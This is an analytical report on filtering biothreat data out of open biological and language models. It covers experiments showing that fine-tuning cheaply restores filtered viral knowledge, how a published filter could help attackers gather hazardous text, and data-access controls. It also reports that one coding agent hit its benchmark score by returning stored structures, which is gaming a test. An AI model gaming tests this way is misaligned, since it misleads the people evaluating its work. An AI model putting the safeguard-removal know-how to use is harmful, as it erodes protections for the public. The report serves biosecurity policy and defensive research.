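In *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, Righetti, Lukosiute and Black write that biosecurity specialists at first distinguished two risks. Chatbots might help novices use existing knowledge, while biological models might extend what experts can do.

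Most biological models are much smaller than frontier language models, and their developers usually publish the weights. Many of these developers are academic or nonprofit groups with a strong tradition of sharing. The Evo 2 team released its weights, code and training data. Rosetta Commons' *Biohub releases open source models that utilize evolution to design disease target* (2026) reports that the team behind the ESM protein models has moved to the nonprofit Biohub and released new open models there.

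### Why developers delete the viruses

Refusal training is hard to apply to these models. A user supplies a sequence and gets back a score or another sequence, so there is usually no request in words to refuse. Filtering data is easier than it is for text, because public databases record which organism each sequence comes from. A developer can therefore remove viral sequences by label, without a classifier.

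Brixi and colleagues excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including animals and plants) from Evo 2's training data, but kept those of bacteriophages, which infect bacteria. They found that Evo 2 predicted the excluded genomes poorly, and that its scores for mutations in human viruses did not correlate with laboratory measurements of their effects.

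ESM3-open, a protein model, was also trained on filtered data. *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1* states that the developers removed data related to viruses and some proteins from organisms on a US government list of dangerous agents. Because ESM3-open can also describe a protein's function in words, they filtered potentially harmful keywords from that part of the model. EvolutionaryScale, which made the model, offered larger ESM3 models, with up to 98 billion weights, through an API.

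### The same model with and without viruses

Checks on a finished model can't show how much the filter changed, because there is no unfiltered twin to compare it with. In October 2026, Maiwald and colleagues, a team from the UK AI Security Institute, SecureBio and several universities, published an experiment that supplied the twins. They trained 23 protein models with the design of ESM-2, an older and widely used member of the ESM family, in five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion weights. The models differed in size and in which viral proteins the team had removed from their data. The four filters are nested, so each one removes everything that the narrower ones do:

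| Filter | What it removes | Entries removed | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 3 | Virus families that infect humans | 55,929 | 0.11% |
| Tier 2 | Virus families that infect any eukaryote | 130,503 | 0.26% |
| Tier 1 | All viruses | 434,907 | 0.88% |
| Tier 0 | All viruses, and similar proteins from other organisms | 2,363,337 | 4.77% |

To save money, the team trained the largest size only without a filter and with the two widest ones.

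It then tested the models on three tasks. The first task hides one amino acid at a time and records the probability that the model gives to the right one. The error is the average of the natural logarithms of these probabilities, as in the fill-in version of WMDP-Bio, but with a minus sign so that a higher number means a larger error. It is measured in nats. Removing all viruses from the training data increased the error on viral proteins by 0.006 nats in the smallest model and 0.173 nats in the largest. The largest filtered model therefore gave the right amino acid about 16% less probability on average than its unfiltered counterpart. The error on other proteins changed by no more than 0.008 nats at any model size.

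The second task is to predict what mutations do. Laboratories have made thousands of mutant versions of certain proteins and measured how well each one works. The model scores a mutation by comparing two probabilities at the same position:

score = log P(new amino acid) − log P(original amino acid)

The team compared the model's ranking of the mutations with the laboratory's. A rank correlation of 1 means the two orders are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. Across 31 sets of experiments on viral proteins, removing all viruses from the training data lowered the largest model's average correlation by 0.124. The drop was 0.068 for the model with 650 million weights and too small to distinguish from chance in the smaller models. Performance on 186 sets of experiments with non-viral proteins stayed nearly the same.

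The third task is to predict which amino acids far apart in the chain touch when the protein folds. The largest model's precision fell by 2.8 percentage points on viral proteins and rose slightly on others.

Filtering had a bigger effect on bigger models, as Rathi and Radford found for text, because unfiltered models learn more about viruses as they grow, while filtered ones improve much less. Going from the smallest to the largest size raised the unfiltered model's correlation on viral mutations by 0.196, but the filtered model's by only 0.071.

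### Most of the loss came from one family

The averages don't show how much the results varied between virus families. Retroviridae, the family that includes HIV, accounted for about 77% of the largest model's loss in the hidden-letter task. In the mutation results, the correlation fell by 0.342 on six sets of retrovirus experiments, which accounted for a little over half of the total drop. Retroviruses are the only family for which the team is confident that the correlation fell. On nine sets of experiments with the influenza family, it fell by just 0.018.

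Filtering can only remove abilities that the model would otherwise have gained. The unfiltered models were best at retroviruses, so filtering could reduce performance most there. ESM-2 is fairly weak on viral proteins compared with other protein models, and filtering a stronger model might produce a larger loss that is more even across viruses.

For biosecurity, the filter's effect on listed pathogens matters more than the headline figures. In the model with 650 million weights, removing all viruses from the training data raised the error by 0.361 nats on proteins from human viruses that are on no official control list, but by only 0.070 nats on proteins from listed pathogens. The filter was therefore least effective on the proteins a government would most want it to cover, apparently because the model had learned little about them even without filtering.

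The results also help developers choose how much to delete. Tier 0 removes 42 times as many entries as tier 3, but at 650 million weights it increased the error on viral proteins only 1.6 times as much. Narrow filters mainly affected the families they removed, and the models did not make up for the missing families by learning from related ones. A developer worried about particular viruses could therefore remove their families and leave the others for virologists.

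### Recovery for less than $80

The team then fine-tuned the filtered models on the viral proteins it had withheld, and counted a model as recovered once it matched the unfiltered model of the same size. Models of every size recovered on average in both the hidden-letter and the mutation tasks. The hidden-letter task at 3 billion weights took the most computation, between 14 and 24 exaFLOPs, where one exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations. This equals 12 to 20 hours on one H100 chip, or $47 to $79 at $4 an hour. The range is wide because the team tested the model only at intervals. By the same conversion, restoring the ability to predict mutations cost about $16 to $23.

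An attack on EleutherAI's filtered language model costs about as much as one on the protein models, but it left the language model behind its unfiltered counterpart. The protein models caught up completely after training on less than 0.5% as many tokens as in pretraining. An attacker would also find data for the protein models more easily. Maiwald and colleagues excluded the cost of collecting sequences from their estimate because most of the relevant ones are already public.

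Larger models cost more to restore, with the price rising from at most $1.50 at 150 million weights to around $15 at 650 million. The team had expected larger models to need less data because they learn faster, but they needed more because they also had more to catch up on. Maiwald and colleagues seem optimistic in suggesting that the cost could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. Between the two largest sizes, the cost grew roughly in proportion to the number of weights. If it kept doing so up to 98 billion weights, the size of the largest ESM3 model, restoring the model would cost about $1,500 to $2,600, which a university group or a small company could easily pay.

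Fine-tuning restored part of the lost ability even without viral data. When the team fine-tuned the filtered 3-billion-weight model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, its correlation on viral mutations rose from 0.141 to 0.214. That closed 63% of the original gap, but only 33% on a second collection of experiments, and an unfiltered model given the same training stayed ahead. EleutherAI's harmless fine-tuning restored nothing, but it also didn't teach its models the task they were tested on.

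All these results come from one model design, with a single training run for each combination of size and data, so chance may explain some of the differences between sizes. The runs were also less than a third as long as those for the original ESM-2. The effect of filtering was still growing when they ended, which suggests that longer training would increase it. But the team tried only one kind of attack, and another that takes fewer resources may exist. It also measured skill with viral proteins, not the ability to cause harm, and there is no benchmark yet for converting a change in rank correlation into a change in risk. The team nevertheless kept its weights, filtered data and fine-tuning code private.

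### Tests on Evo 2

Two groups have tried to undo the filter in Evo 2. Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, fine-tuned the 7-billion-weight version on 110 genomes of viruses that infect humans, then measured its perplexity on 12 others. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options for the next letter, so guessing at random among DNA's four letters gives 4. Evo 2 scored 3.83 on the unseen viruses before fine-tuning and 3.55 afterwards. A control version fine-tuned on bacteriophages scored 3.73, and the difference between the two fine-tuned versions was not statistically significant.

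Black and colleagues also tested whether the models could identify mutations that help the COVID-19 virus escape antibodies. None of the versions had been trained on that virus. The version fine-tuned on human viruses scored 0.59, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while the original and the control did no better than chance. EVEscape, a specialised tool for this task, scored 0.8. An attacker seeking this ability would do better with EVEscape than with a repaired Evo 2, although one repaired model might be useful for many other tasks.

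These numbers show that fine-tuning helped, but not how much of the lost ability it restored. Black and colleagues would have needed to compare the results with a version of Evo 2 trained with the viruses included, and none exists. Making one would have meant repeating a training run of 2.4 trillion tokens and building the model that Evo 2's developers had deliberately avoided. Black and colleagues also had to shorten the stretch of DNA that the model can process at once from a million letters to 4,096, so they may have underestimated what a better-equipped attacker could do.

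Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, found that how well fine-tuning restores filtered capabilities depends on how closely the viruses used for fine-tuning are related to those used for testing. After less than one chip-hour of fine-tuning on close relatives of an unseen species, Evo 2 predicted that species about as well as harmless DNA from its own training data. With more distant relatives, perplexity fell by about 20% in one test and hardly at all in another.

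A longer run of about 29 chip-hours raised Evo 2's correlation on viral mutations from 0.034 to 0.164. That is close to the score of ESM-2, which served as a substitute for the missing unfiltered model. ESM-2 is an imperfect substitute because it works on proteins instead of DNA and its own score on viruses is low.

Wei and colleagues also reached a correlation of 0.159 without any fine-tuning, by fitting a simple statistical model to Evo 2's internal activations. They conclude that the knowledge may already be in the model despite the filter. This is probably too strong, because the same procedure gave about 0.10 with a Llama text model never trained on DNA sequences. Much of the apparent knowledge must therefore have come from the laboratory measurements used for the fitting. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the correlations are modest and that malicious users could not readily exploit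 the model as it stands.

### Controlling the data instead

If anyone with the right data can restore a filtered model, a government could try to control that data. Maiwald and colleagues consider their results encouraging for this approach, because their models needed sequences from a virus family to perform well on that family.

The most developed proposal comes from Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*. Maiwald is one of its authors. It sorts data into five Biosecurity Data Levels according to what an AI model could learn from them:

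| Level | Kind of data | Access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nearly all biological data | Open |
| 1 | Sequences and structures of viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed, with records of use |
| 2 | Traits of animal viruses, such as which species they can infect | Accredited users |
| 3 | Traits of human viruses, such as how easily they spread | Approval for each use |
| 4 | Variants of potential pandemic viruses with enhanced traits | Screening in advance |

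For the two highest levels, scientists would work in a trusted research environment. They would send their code to a secure computer that holds the data, and only results that had passed a check could leave. Health researchers in England already use patient records this way. An independent Pathogen Data Board would write the rules, which would bind private companies as well as government-funded scientists.

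Bloomfield and colleagues argue that such controls could make open models safer to release, because attackers would lack the data for fine-tuning. But their framework covers only newly created data, so it would not have stopped Maiwald and colleagues from restoring their models with sequences that are already public. The proposal also assumes that measurements of what viruses do are more dangerous than sequences alone. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that this needs testing, since several models predict viral fitness from sequences only. The protein experiment is further evidence against this assumption, because fine-tuning on sequences was enough to restore the prediction of mutation effects.

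The controls would also hinder research. Open data lets a laboratory check another's work or start on a vaccine without asking permission. Committees that control access to human genetic data for the US National Institutes of Health can take months to decide on a request, and scientists have complained that some decisions seem arbitrary. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore want guaranteed deadlines, a right of appeal and an exemption for pathogens that are causing a major outbreak. They also want public money for the secure computers, which small laboratories could not afford.

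Under the proposal, the weights of a model trained on the most hazardous data could not leave the secure environment, so a small open developer could use the data for research but could not publish the resulting model. Other countries would need similar rules, or developers could get the data there. *The time window before biological AI spreads* warns that outsiders cannot easily judge what a model might do if its training data is secret or under state control.

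### Can coding agents rebuild a tool that its developer withholds?

A developer can also keep a biological tool private and publish only a paper about it. This used to protect the tool fairly well, because rebuilding it took a skilled team. *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it still does by asking four AI coding agents to rebuild three tools. Each agent had 12 hours, one modest graphics chip and no internet access. It received the training data and either the abstract or the full text of the tool's paper.

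The first tool designs drug-like molecules, and its developer has never released the code. All four agents matched it on the chosen measure, the share of generated molecules that are chemically valid. The second tool, ProteinMPNN, is open and finds an amino acid sequence to fit a given protein shape. When given the full paper, Claude Opus 5 averaged 109.5% of the original's score, and the open-weight Kimi K3 averaged 92%. The agents concentrated on one measure that the original developers had no reason to maximise, so a score above 100% doesn't mean a better tool. An average attempt cost about $13 for the first tool and $19 for the second.

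No agent clearly rebuilt RFdiffusion3, a more complex tool that generates protein shapes. GPT-5.6 Sol scored around 100%, but only by returning known structures from a lookup table. Claude Opus 5 scored 60% at best, with shapes that lacked one of the main structural elements of natural proteins. The time limit may have contributed to these failures, because even the original training code scored zero under the same conditions.

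Withholding the details of a method made little difference. On ProteinMPNN, the agents averaged 84.5% with only the abstract and 92.2% with the whole paper. They may have relied partly on memory, since ProteinMPNN's code has been public for years and an automated check found signs of recall in 17 of 24 attempts. The closed tool is a better test of withholding, and the check found such signs in only 3 of 24 attempts at it. However, producing valid molecules is an easy target and only part of what that tool does.

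The agents also received their training data ready to use, so Muthupandiyan and colleagues suggest exploring data governance next. A developer who keeps the code and a unique dataset private is better protected than these results suggest, but one who trained a small tool on public data gains little by withholding the tool.

Large models are still hard to copy because training them takes so much computing. EvolutionaryScale says training its largest ESM3 model took 10²⁴ operations, which would cost about $3.3 million at the prices Maiwald and colleagues used. Keeping such a model's weights private therefore puts it out of reach for most people. If a filtered version were published, they would only have to pay for fine-tuning, which costs far less.

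## Which filters, corpora and models have been released, and is publishing them safe?

As of December 2026, a small developer can study the filtered models, code and training data that EleutherAI has published for researchers. But no laboratory or biosecurity nonprofit appears to offer a tested biothreat filter for training data that others can download and run, and no open text corpus appears to come with biothreat material already removed.

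### What EleutherAI published

The largest part of the release is a set of 18 models. EleutherAI's model page, *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, lists the unfiltered baseline and its variants, which have different filters, post-training safeguards or both. Researchers can also download copies saved during training to see when a filtered model starts to fall behind the unfiltered one.

The unfiltered model has an Apache 2.0 licence, which permits commercial use, but EleutherAI says none of the models is intended for deployment. EleutherAI never trained them to follow instructions, and they often repeat themselves and work only in English. In early 2026 the strongly filtered model had about 160 downloads a month on Hugging Face, compared with more than three million for gpt-oss-120b.

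The same page gives scores for the extra-weak filter, which the paper leaves out. On the fill-in version of WMDP-Bio, the resulting model scored 29.4%, compared with 36.3% for the unfiltered model and 24.4% for the strongly filtered one. Guessing gives 25%, so the extra-weak filter removed

(36.3 − 29.4) / (36.3 − 25) ≈ 61%

of the unfiltered model's above-chance score, while discarding about a ninth as many pretraining documents as the strong filter. On the robust multiple-choice questions, the score fell only from 43.0% to 38.0%. With this classifier, a developer who wants scores close to chance still has to throw away a lot of harmless text.

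EleutherAI also published its pretraining and annealing data, and labels both unfiltered. The pretraining mix has about 410 million documents and is a 1.37-terabyte download. The header of its description, *Deep Ignorance Model Suite*, lists no licence, so a company might want legal advice before training a product on it.

EleutherAI's collection on Hugging Face lacks the trained classifier, the full blocklist and a filtered corpus, the three things a developer would want most. The paper links to filtering and evaluation code and includes the prompts that produced the blocklist, a random sample of 100 of the 6,178 terms, and the settings for training the classifier. A competent team could use these to build a similar filter, but not an identical one, because a language model asked for key terms again will give a somewhat different list. The team would then have to choose its own threshold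 and test the result.

EleutherAI writes that, out of caution, it did not release "our dataset of filtered pretraining data". This could mean the documents that the filters removed or the corpus that was left, and the Hugging Face collection contains neither. Caution is a better reason for withholding the removed documents, which would make a ready-made collection of biothreat proxy text. The documents are not secret, because they are all in the unfiltered mixes, so EleutherAI has withheld only the information about which ones the filters removed.

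Anyone rebuilding the filter also needs labelled examples. The WMDP proxy papers are available to researchers who register and apply for access. The keyword list used to keep hazardous topics out of the benchmark's general biology papers has not been shared, and neither has information on which paper each test question came from.

### Other corpora and classifiers

Small developers can choose from several good open corpora. EleutherAI's *The Common Pile v0.1* presents 8 terabytes of openly licensed and public-domain text, the result of two years' work, and two models trained on it. *OPEN-SCI-REF 0.01*, from the nonprofit LAION, compares corpora by training similar models on each. Models trained on Nemotron-CC HQ consistently performed best, followed by those trained on DCLM (the web corpus that EleutherAI used) and then FineWeb-Edu.

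These rankings measure how capable the resulting models are, not how safe. A developer who followed them would pick Nemotron-CC HQ, but nobody has published a test of EleutherAI's filter on that corpus. Part of the corpus is synthetic text, which can reintroduce hazardous biology content.

Casper and colleagues note that makers of open datasets commonly block websites known for adult or toxic content but have no standard method for doing so. *Apertus* (2025) describes a multilingual open model whose developers trained toxicity classifiers for nine languages and published them all. One shared model turns a document into a list of numbers, and a small classifier for each language scores those numbers. The developers then removed the most toxic 5% of documents in each language. The same design could extend a biothreat filter beyond English if someone supplied labelled examples in each language.

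A few classifiers do target biology, but they screen conversations. quanshu01's *BioSafe-Guard* flags requests to design toxins, but it was trained on only 600 prompts, all built from one template. jang1563's *Constitutional BioGuard v4* screens question-answer pairs, and anyone can download it and use it commercially. Its developer calls it a research prototype and reports that it caught 32% of the harmful biology in one outside test. Both classifiers would probably do badly on web pages and scientific papers, which look nothing like their training examples.

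*A Biosecurity Agent for Lifecycle LLM Biosecurity Alignment* (2025) comes closer to what a developer needs, because it describes a tool with four modes, one of which cleans datasets. The paper tests this mode on CORD-19, a large collection of papers about coronaviruses. That is a much narrower test than running it on a web corpus, where nearly everything is unrelated to biology.

| Artefact | Maker | Licence | Openness | Fit for production? |
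|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 Deep Ignorance models | EleutherAI | Apache 2.0 for the unfiltered model | Open download | No, for research only |
| Filtering and evaluation code | EleutherAI | See repository | Open download | As a starting point |
| Pretraining and annealing mixes | EleutherAI | None named for the pretraining mix | Open download | Only after filtering |
| Trained classifier, full blocklist and filtered corpus | EleutherAI | None | Not in the Hugging Face collection | Not available there |
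| WMDP proxy papers | WMDP team | See access terms | Registration required | For building and testing filters |
| Common Pile | EleutherAI | Open licences and public domain | Open download | Yes, but with no known biothreat filter |
| Toxicity classifiers | *Apertus* team | Described as open source | Open download | For toxicity, not biology |
| BioSafe-Guard | quanshu01 | CC BY-NC 4.0 | Manual approval | No, screens prompts for research |
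| Constitutional BioGuard v4 | jang1563 | MIT | Open download | No, a research prototype |

Developers of biological models have a slightly better option. Evo 2's published training data already excludes certain viruses, so other groups can train on that filtered corpus directly.

### Filters that stay private

Several large developers say they filter their training data, but outsiders can't reuse filters that haven't been published. OpenAI has disclosed more than most about how it filtered gpt-oss's training data, but it has not published the filters. Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, has also announced data filtering. Maiwald and colleagues say that filtering out dual-use information is common in production models, with Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma 3 among their examples.

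Casper and colleagues complain that the documentation for such models often omits how much data the developer removed and how much compute the filtering took. Without those details, nobody can tell why filtering worked in one model and failed in another.

EleutherAI attributes part of this secrecy to the risk of copyright lawsuits. A company could avoid much of that risk by publishing its filter without the corpus, but the filter might still reveal something about the data it was built for.

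### Which releases are public goods?

Any number of developers can use the same filter or corpus, but access to some of them is restricted. EleutherAI's models, code and data mixes are public goods in the full sense, as are the Common Pile, the *Apertus* classifiers and BioGuard. The WMDP papers and BioSafe-Guard are club goods, which many people can share, but only with permission. OpenAI's filters benefit the public only through the models trained with them.

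Access restrictions can greatly limit the use of a released model, as they do for the BioSafe-Guard classifier. quanshu01 admits only individual verified researchers, reviews every request by hand, forbids redistribution and may withdraw access at any time. The licence also prohibits commercial use, so a start-up couldn't put the classifier in a product even if one of its staff got access.

Markets tend to supply too little of such things. Suppose a good filter costs $300,000 to build and is worth $50,000 to each of 20 small developers. It would be worth $1 million to them together, but none would build it alone. The public would also benefit if the filter prevented an attack, but it has no way to pay the developer for that. A large company might build the filter for its own models but see no reason to spend staff time documenting it for others.

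Companies sometimes give safeguards away, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss-safeguard. They may gain goodwill, free testing or influence over standards. Public goods theory predicts that companies will share some safeguards, but too few, which fits the inventory fairly well.

Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* found safeguards in 95% of frontier language models but only 1.4% of other biological AI models. Lack of money may be one reason for the gap, but many specialised models may also do nothing that needs a safeguard. About 46% of the models in the data share their training data, so many developers in this field are willing to publish their work.

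O'Brien (2026, *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*) thinks open-weight developers are "only now barely investing" in filtering, which he considers the simplest approach, and have neglected the science needed for something more robust. Better sharing would help with the underinvestment in filtering but would do little for the neglected science, because nobody yet has a robust method to share.

### How a published filter could help an attacker

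A developer uses a data filter to discard the documents it flags, but someone else could run the same filter to collect them.

*RedSage* (2026) did the equivalent for a legitimate purpose, building a language model for cybersecurity. It trained a classifier from the same ModernBERT family as EleutherAI's to recognise cybersecurity text, then ran it on FineWeb, a very large public web corpus. The classifier picked out about 125 million documents, less than 1% of the total. After filtering these further and removing duplicates, *RedSage* trained its model on about 13 million of them.

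This matters for biology because filtering relies on attackers not having good data. An attacker who wants to restore a filtered model's knowledge has to find suitable text, and the better a published filter is, the more it would help them find it.

EleutherAI's filter would help an attacker only modestly. Even the extra-weak version would leave them with about 3.9 million documents, many of them ordinary biomedicine. Somebody who can run a classifier on a web corpus can also search the scientific literature, or have an AI agent do it. A filter trained on specialists' judgments of which documents are truly dangerous would help more, because amateurs lack that judgment.

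An attacker could also study a published filter for gaps. People can get past a deployment-time filter by rephrasing a request until it works, but a data filter is harder to exploit this way because it is applied before the model is released. Someone could post hazardous text that avoids the blocked terms, hoping a future model will be trained on it, but this would be slow and uncertain, and the writer would already need the knowledge. The more practical danger is that an attacker could use the gaps to guess which subjects a filtered model can still answer questions about.

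Publishing a filter allows well-meaning people to find its gaps, which secrecy wouldn't close. EleutherAI has invited outsiders to stress-test its models for this reason. But widespread use of one filter would also spread its mistakes. Tse and colleagues warn that when many applications depend on a few open models, a flaw in one model can cause related failures across all of them. Similarly, a subject missing from a popular blocklist would go unfiltered in the training data of every model that relied on it.

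### Ways to share a filter with less risk

Filtering out harmless proxies, as both EleutherAI and Rathi and Radford did, works well for research into methods. It doesn't show whether a filter for real use is safe to publish, because that filter would need examples of the harmful material it was meant to catch.

Gated access is the obvious compromise for a filter of that kind. An organisation could check who is asking and why, as BioSafe-Guard's developers do, while accepting companies as well as researchers. Reviewing applications would cost money, and reviewers would have to judge applicants from many countries. If an approved user leaked a copy, the organisation could not recall it.

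An operator could also run the filter as a service. Developers would upload documents and get back a decision on each, while the filter stayed on the operator's machines. The operator could update the filter and notice suspicious customers. But a dishonest customer could still keep the flagged documents, or use the decisions to train a copy of the filter, much as EleutherAI's classifier learned from Llama's labels. So the operator would have to vet customers anyway. Honest developers might also be reluctant to show their training data to an outsider, given the risk of copyright claims.

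Publishing only the cleaned corpus can still expose the harmful documents that were filtered out. If the original is public, as EleutherAI's mixes are, anyone can compare the two versions and see what was removed. A crude filter makes the harmful documents harder to find because most of what it removes is harmless, while a precise filter leaves a shorter list with a larger share of harmful documents.

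The makers of a new corpus could largely avoid this problem by removing biothreat text along with spam, duplicates and badly written pages before publishing. Someone comparing the corpus with the raw web would then find a vast number of pages missing and little sign of why each was removed. This seems the best option for developers who pretrain their own models, but corpus makers would have to withhold the reason for each removal, which they might otherwise publish for transparency.

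A finished model reveals the least, because it contains neither the removed documents nor a list of them. It also suits the many small developers who only fine-tune. If the filter is good and similar unfiltered models are already available, publishing a filtered base model adds very little risk. But it is expensive to pretrain a model good enough that people choose it for reasons other than safety.

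### Why two research teams chose differently

EleutherAI published nearly everything except the sorted data. Maiwald and colleagues withheld their weights, data and fine-tuning code. The UK AI Security Institute took part in both projects, so the difference doesn't simply come from one institution being more cautious than another.

EleutherAI mainly found that a safeguard worked better than expected, and it argued that its models were weaker than others already available. Maiwald and colleagues, by contrast, showed that a safeguard was cheap to undo. They acknowledge that this conclusion could be an information hazard, meaning true information that could help someone cause harm. They published it because it shows the need for other protection, such as controls on access to models and data, but withheld the files to reduce the risk.

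Protein models also call for more care, because one that predicts the effects of viral mutations could be used directly in a harmful project. A language model's ability to answer quiz questions on proxy knowledge is less directly useful for making a weapon.

It is less clear how much the secrecy achieves. All their sequences come from public databases, and the paper explains how they chose the proteins to remove and how they trained and fine-tuned the models, in enough detail for other specialists to repeat the work. The original ESM-2 is also public, and its developers trained it for longer. Someone who wants a model that can handle viral proteins can download it instead of fine-tuning a filtered one.

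Withholding the fine-tuning code seems sensible, because releasing it would save an attacker effort and give an ordinary developer very little. The case for withholding the filtered weights is weaker, because they would let other researchers check the result and look for longer-lasting safeguards without giving an attacker much that ESM-2 doesn't. Maiwald and colleagues could reasonably have released their filtered models, and EleutherAI could reasonably have released its trained classifier, at least to approved users.

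### Who paid, and who would keep a filter current?

The cloud company CoreWeave donated the chips that EleutherAI used to develop its filters, and EleutherAI ran its pretraining under a computing contract worth $476,000. A fellowship from the Cambridge programme ERA paid for part of O'Brien's time. The tampering experiments ran on Isambard, a British research cluster. Maiwald and colleagues also used public computing, on the Isambard-AI supercomputer, which the University of Bristol operates with government funding.

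This kind of support suits a research project, which ends when the paper comes out, but a filter needs maintenance for as long as people use it. New papers introduce new terms, and specialists change their minds about which findings are dangerous. Developers adopt new corpora, add languages and train on more synthetic text, and any of these changes can make an old threshold wrong. Users also need someone to answer their questions. For the Deep Ignorance models, EleutherAI directs them to a Discord channel and suggests tagging O'Brien for a faster reply.

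An improved filter would not change models that developers had already trained. The maintainer would have to number each version of the filter, record which models used it, and warn developers about serious gaps. Developers would then have to decide whether a gap was bad enough to justify pretraining a new model, and people using the old model might never switch.

No organisation has taken on this job. ROOST maintains free safety tools, but they work at deployment. SecureBio has the biological expertise, and the UK AI Security Institute has technical staff and public funding. It would make sense for biosecurity specialists to maintain the labels and test questions under restricted access, and for the makers of open corpora to run the filter, since they already process all the text. Governments would probably have to pay for the specialists, because the small developers who would benefit most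 have the least money.

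## What would a small developer save by using shared safeguards?

The value of maintaining a shared filter depends on how much it saves the developers who use it. Filtering requires deciding which biology is hazardous, labeling examples, training a classifier, running it over a corpus, and showing that the finished model lacks the hazardous knowledge. One group can do the early steps for everyone, but each developer has to repeat some of the later ones.

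### The filter's share of the arithmetic

By EleutherAI's count, training one of its 6.9-billion-weight models took 3.14 × 10²² arithmetic operations. Building the two-stage filter and running it on all the training data took 2.62 × 10²⁰, or 0.83% as many. Five jobs account for nearly all of the filter's operations:

| Job | Operations | Share of the filter's total |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting labels from Llama 3.3 70B | 4.45 × 10¹⁹ | 17% |
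| Rewriting papers as articles, lectures and exams | 1.33 × 10²⁰ | 51% |
| Training the classifier | 6.08 × 10¹⁸ | 2% |
| Running the classifier on the pretraining data | 6.92 × 10¹⁹ | 26% |
| Running the classifier on the annealing data | 7.77 × 10¹⁸ | 3% |

Labelling, rewriting and training the classifier make up about 70% of the total, and a developer who could download the finished classifier would skip all three. Running the classifier makes up about 29%, and anyone with a new corpus has to repeat that step.

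This split is uncertain because EleutherAI's compute estimate attributes the rewriting to the 70-billion-weight Llama 3.3, while its description of the method names Llama 3.1 8B, about a ninth of the size. If the smaller model did the rewriting and the estimate assumed the larger one, building the filter took a little under half of the total. The filter would still be negligible compared with the training run, at least in terms of computation.

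### Why the bill is bigger than that

A developer who rents chips pays by the hour, however little arithmetic the chips do. EleutherAI's filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 chips, while training one model took 15,632 chip-hours:

1.5 days × 24 hours × 80 chips = 2,880 chip-hours

2,880 ÷ 15,632 ≈ 18%

Filtering therefore occupied the chips for 18% as long as training did, though it needed only 0.25% as much arithmetic. If the day and a half covers only running the filter, each chip averaged about 7 trillion operations a second, compared with 558 trillion during training.

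EleutherAI doesn't explain the difference, but the design of the pipeline suggests some causes. The search for blocklist terms runs on ordinary processors, and EleutherAI left it out of the count because it takes so little computation. If it ran on the same rented machines, the expensive chips sat idle during the search. The classifier is also small enough that a chip may finish a batch of documents before the next one has loaded. EleutherAI also had little reason to optimise a job that took only two days.

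At mid-October rental prices for H100 chips, the filtering run would cost between $7,900 and $10,200, and training one model would cost between $43,000 and $55,000. The low estimates use the price of completed rentals, $2.74 per chip-hour, and the high estimates use the median advertised price, $3.53 (EconoTimes, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour*, 2026). These estimates will soon be out of date. One-year H100 contracts rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026 (SemiAnalysis, *The Great GPU Shortage*, 2026), so the number of chip-hours is a better guide than the dollar figures.

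A developer who downloaded a published classifier would save the roughly $2,500 it takes to build the filter but still pay about $8,000 to run it. The saving is the cost of about 900 chip-hours at the lower price, assuming that the chips that labelled and rewrote the documents worked at a tenth of the speed they reached in training.

A well-engineered shared pipeline might cut a developer's computing bill more than a shared classifier would. The developer could run the word search on cheap, ordinary processors and rent H100s only to classify the suspect documents. If the classifier again ran at a tenth of training speed, it would process those documents in about 380 chip-hours, for roughly $1,000 plus the cost of the ordinary processors.

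### A larger model

A model with 6.9 billion weights is small by current standards. A more realistic case is a model with 32 billion weights trained on 6 trillion tokens, the upper end of the family described in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025). These models are fully open, which means that their developer, the nonprofit Ai2, publishes the data and code as well as the weights.

The cost of running a filter grows with the amount of text. The cost of training grows with the amount of text multiplied by the number of weights, and a standard estimate is six operations per weight per token:

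filter: 7.7 × 10¹⁹ × (6,000 billion ÷ 550 billion) ≈ 8.4 × 10²⁰ operations

training: 6 × 32 billion × 6 trillion ≈ 1.15 × 10²⁴ operations

| | 6.9 billion weights, 550 billion tokens | 32 billion weights, 6 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Running the filter, as a share of training operations | 0.25% | 0.07% |
| Chip-hours to run the filter | 2,880 | 31,400 |
| Chip-hours to train the model | 15,632 | 573,000 |
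| Filter's hours as a share of training hours | 18% | 5.5% |
| Cost of running the filter at $2.74 an hour | $7,900 | $86,000 |
| Cost of training at $2.74 an hour | $43,000 | $1.6 million |

The second column assumes that the larger corpus has the same proportion of suspect documents, that they are about as long, and that the developer uses EleutherAI's pipeline without improvements. More documents would go to the classifier if the corpus contained more science or if the developer filtered before removing duplicates. The estimate also assumes that training runs as efficiently as EleutherAI's did. EleutherAI used 8.32 operations per weight per token because its software repeated some calculations to save memory. With that number, the filter's share of operations falls to 0.05%.

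*Olmo 3* (2025), which describes a later Ai2 model with 32 billion weights, reports that about 56 days passed between the start of training and the evaluation of the finished reasoning model, on a cluster of 1,024 H100s. That is 1.38 million chip-hours, or $2.75 million at the $2 per chip-hour its developers assumed. This total includes the later stages of training and time lost when the cluster was unstable. Running the filter would add a little over 2% to it.

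The percentage falls as models grow, but the dollar cost rises about elevenfold. A group that can raise more than a million dollars for training can probably raise $86,000 for filtering. It may still question the value of filtering, which depends on someone having done the more expensive work of choosing what to filter and testing the result.

### Judgment and proof cost more than computing

EleutherAI did not have to work out which biology material to remove from its training data, because Li, Pan and colleagues had already done so for the WMDP benchmark. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) puts the cost of the test at over $200,000 for 4,157 questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, or about $48 each. If questions in all three subjects cost the same, the 1,273 biology questions would account for about $61,000.

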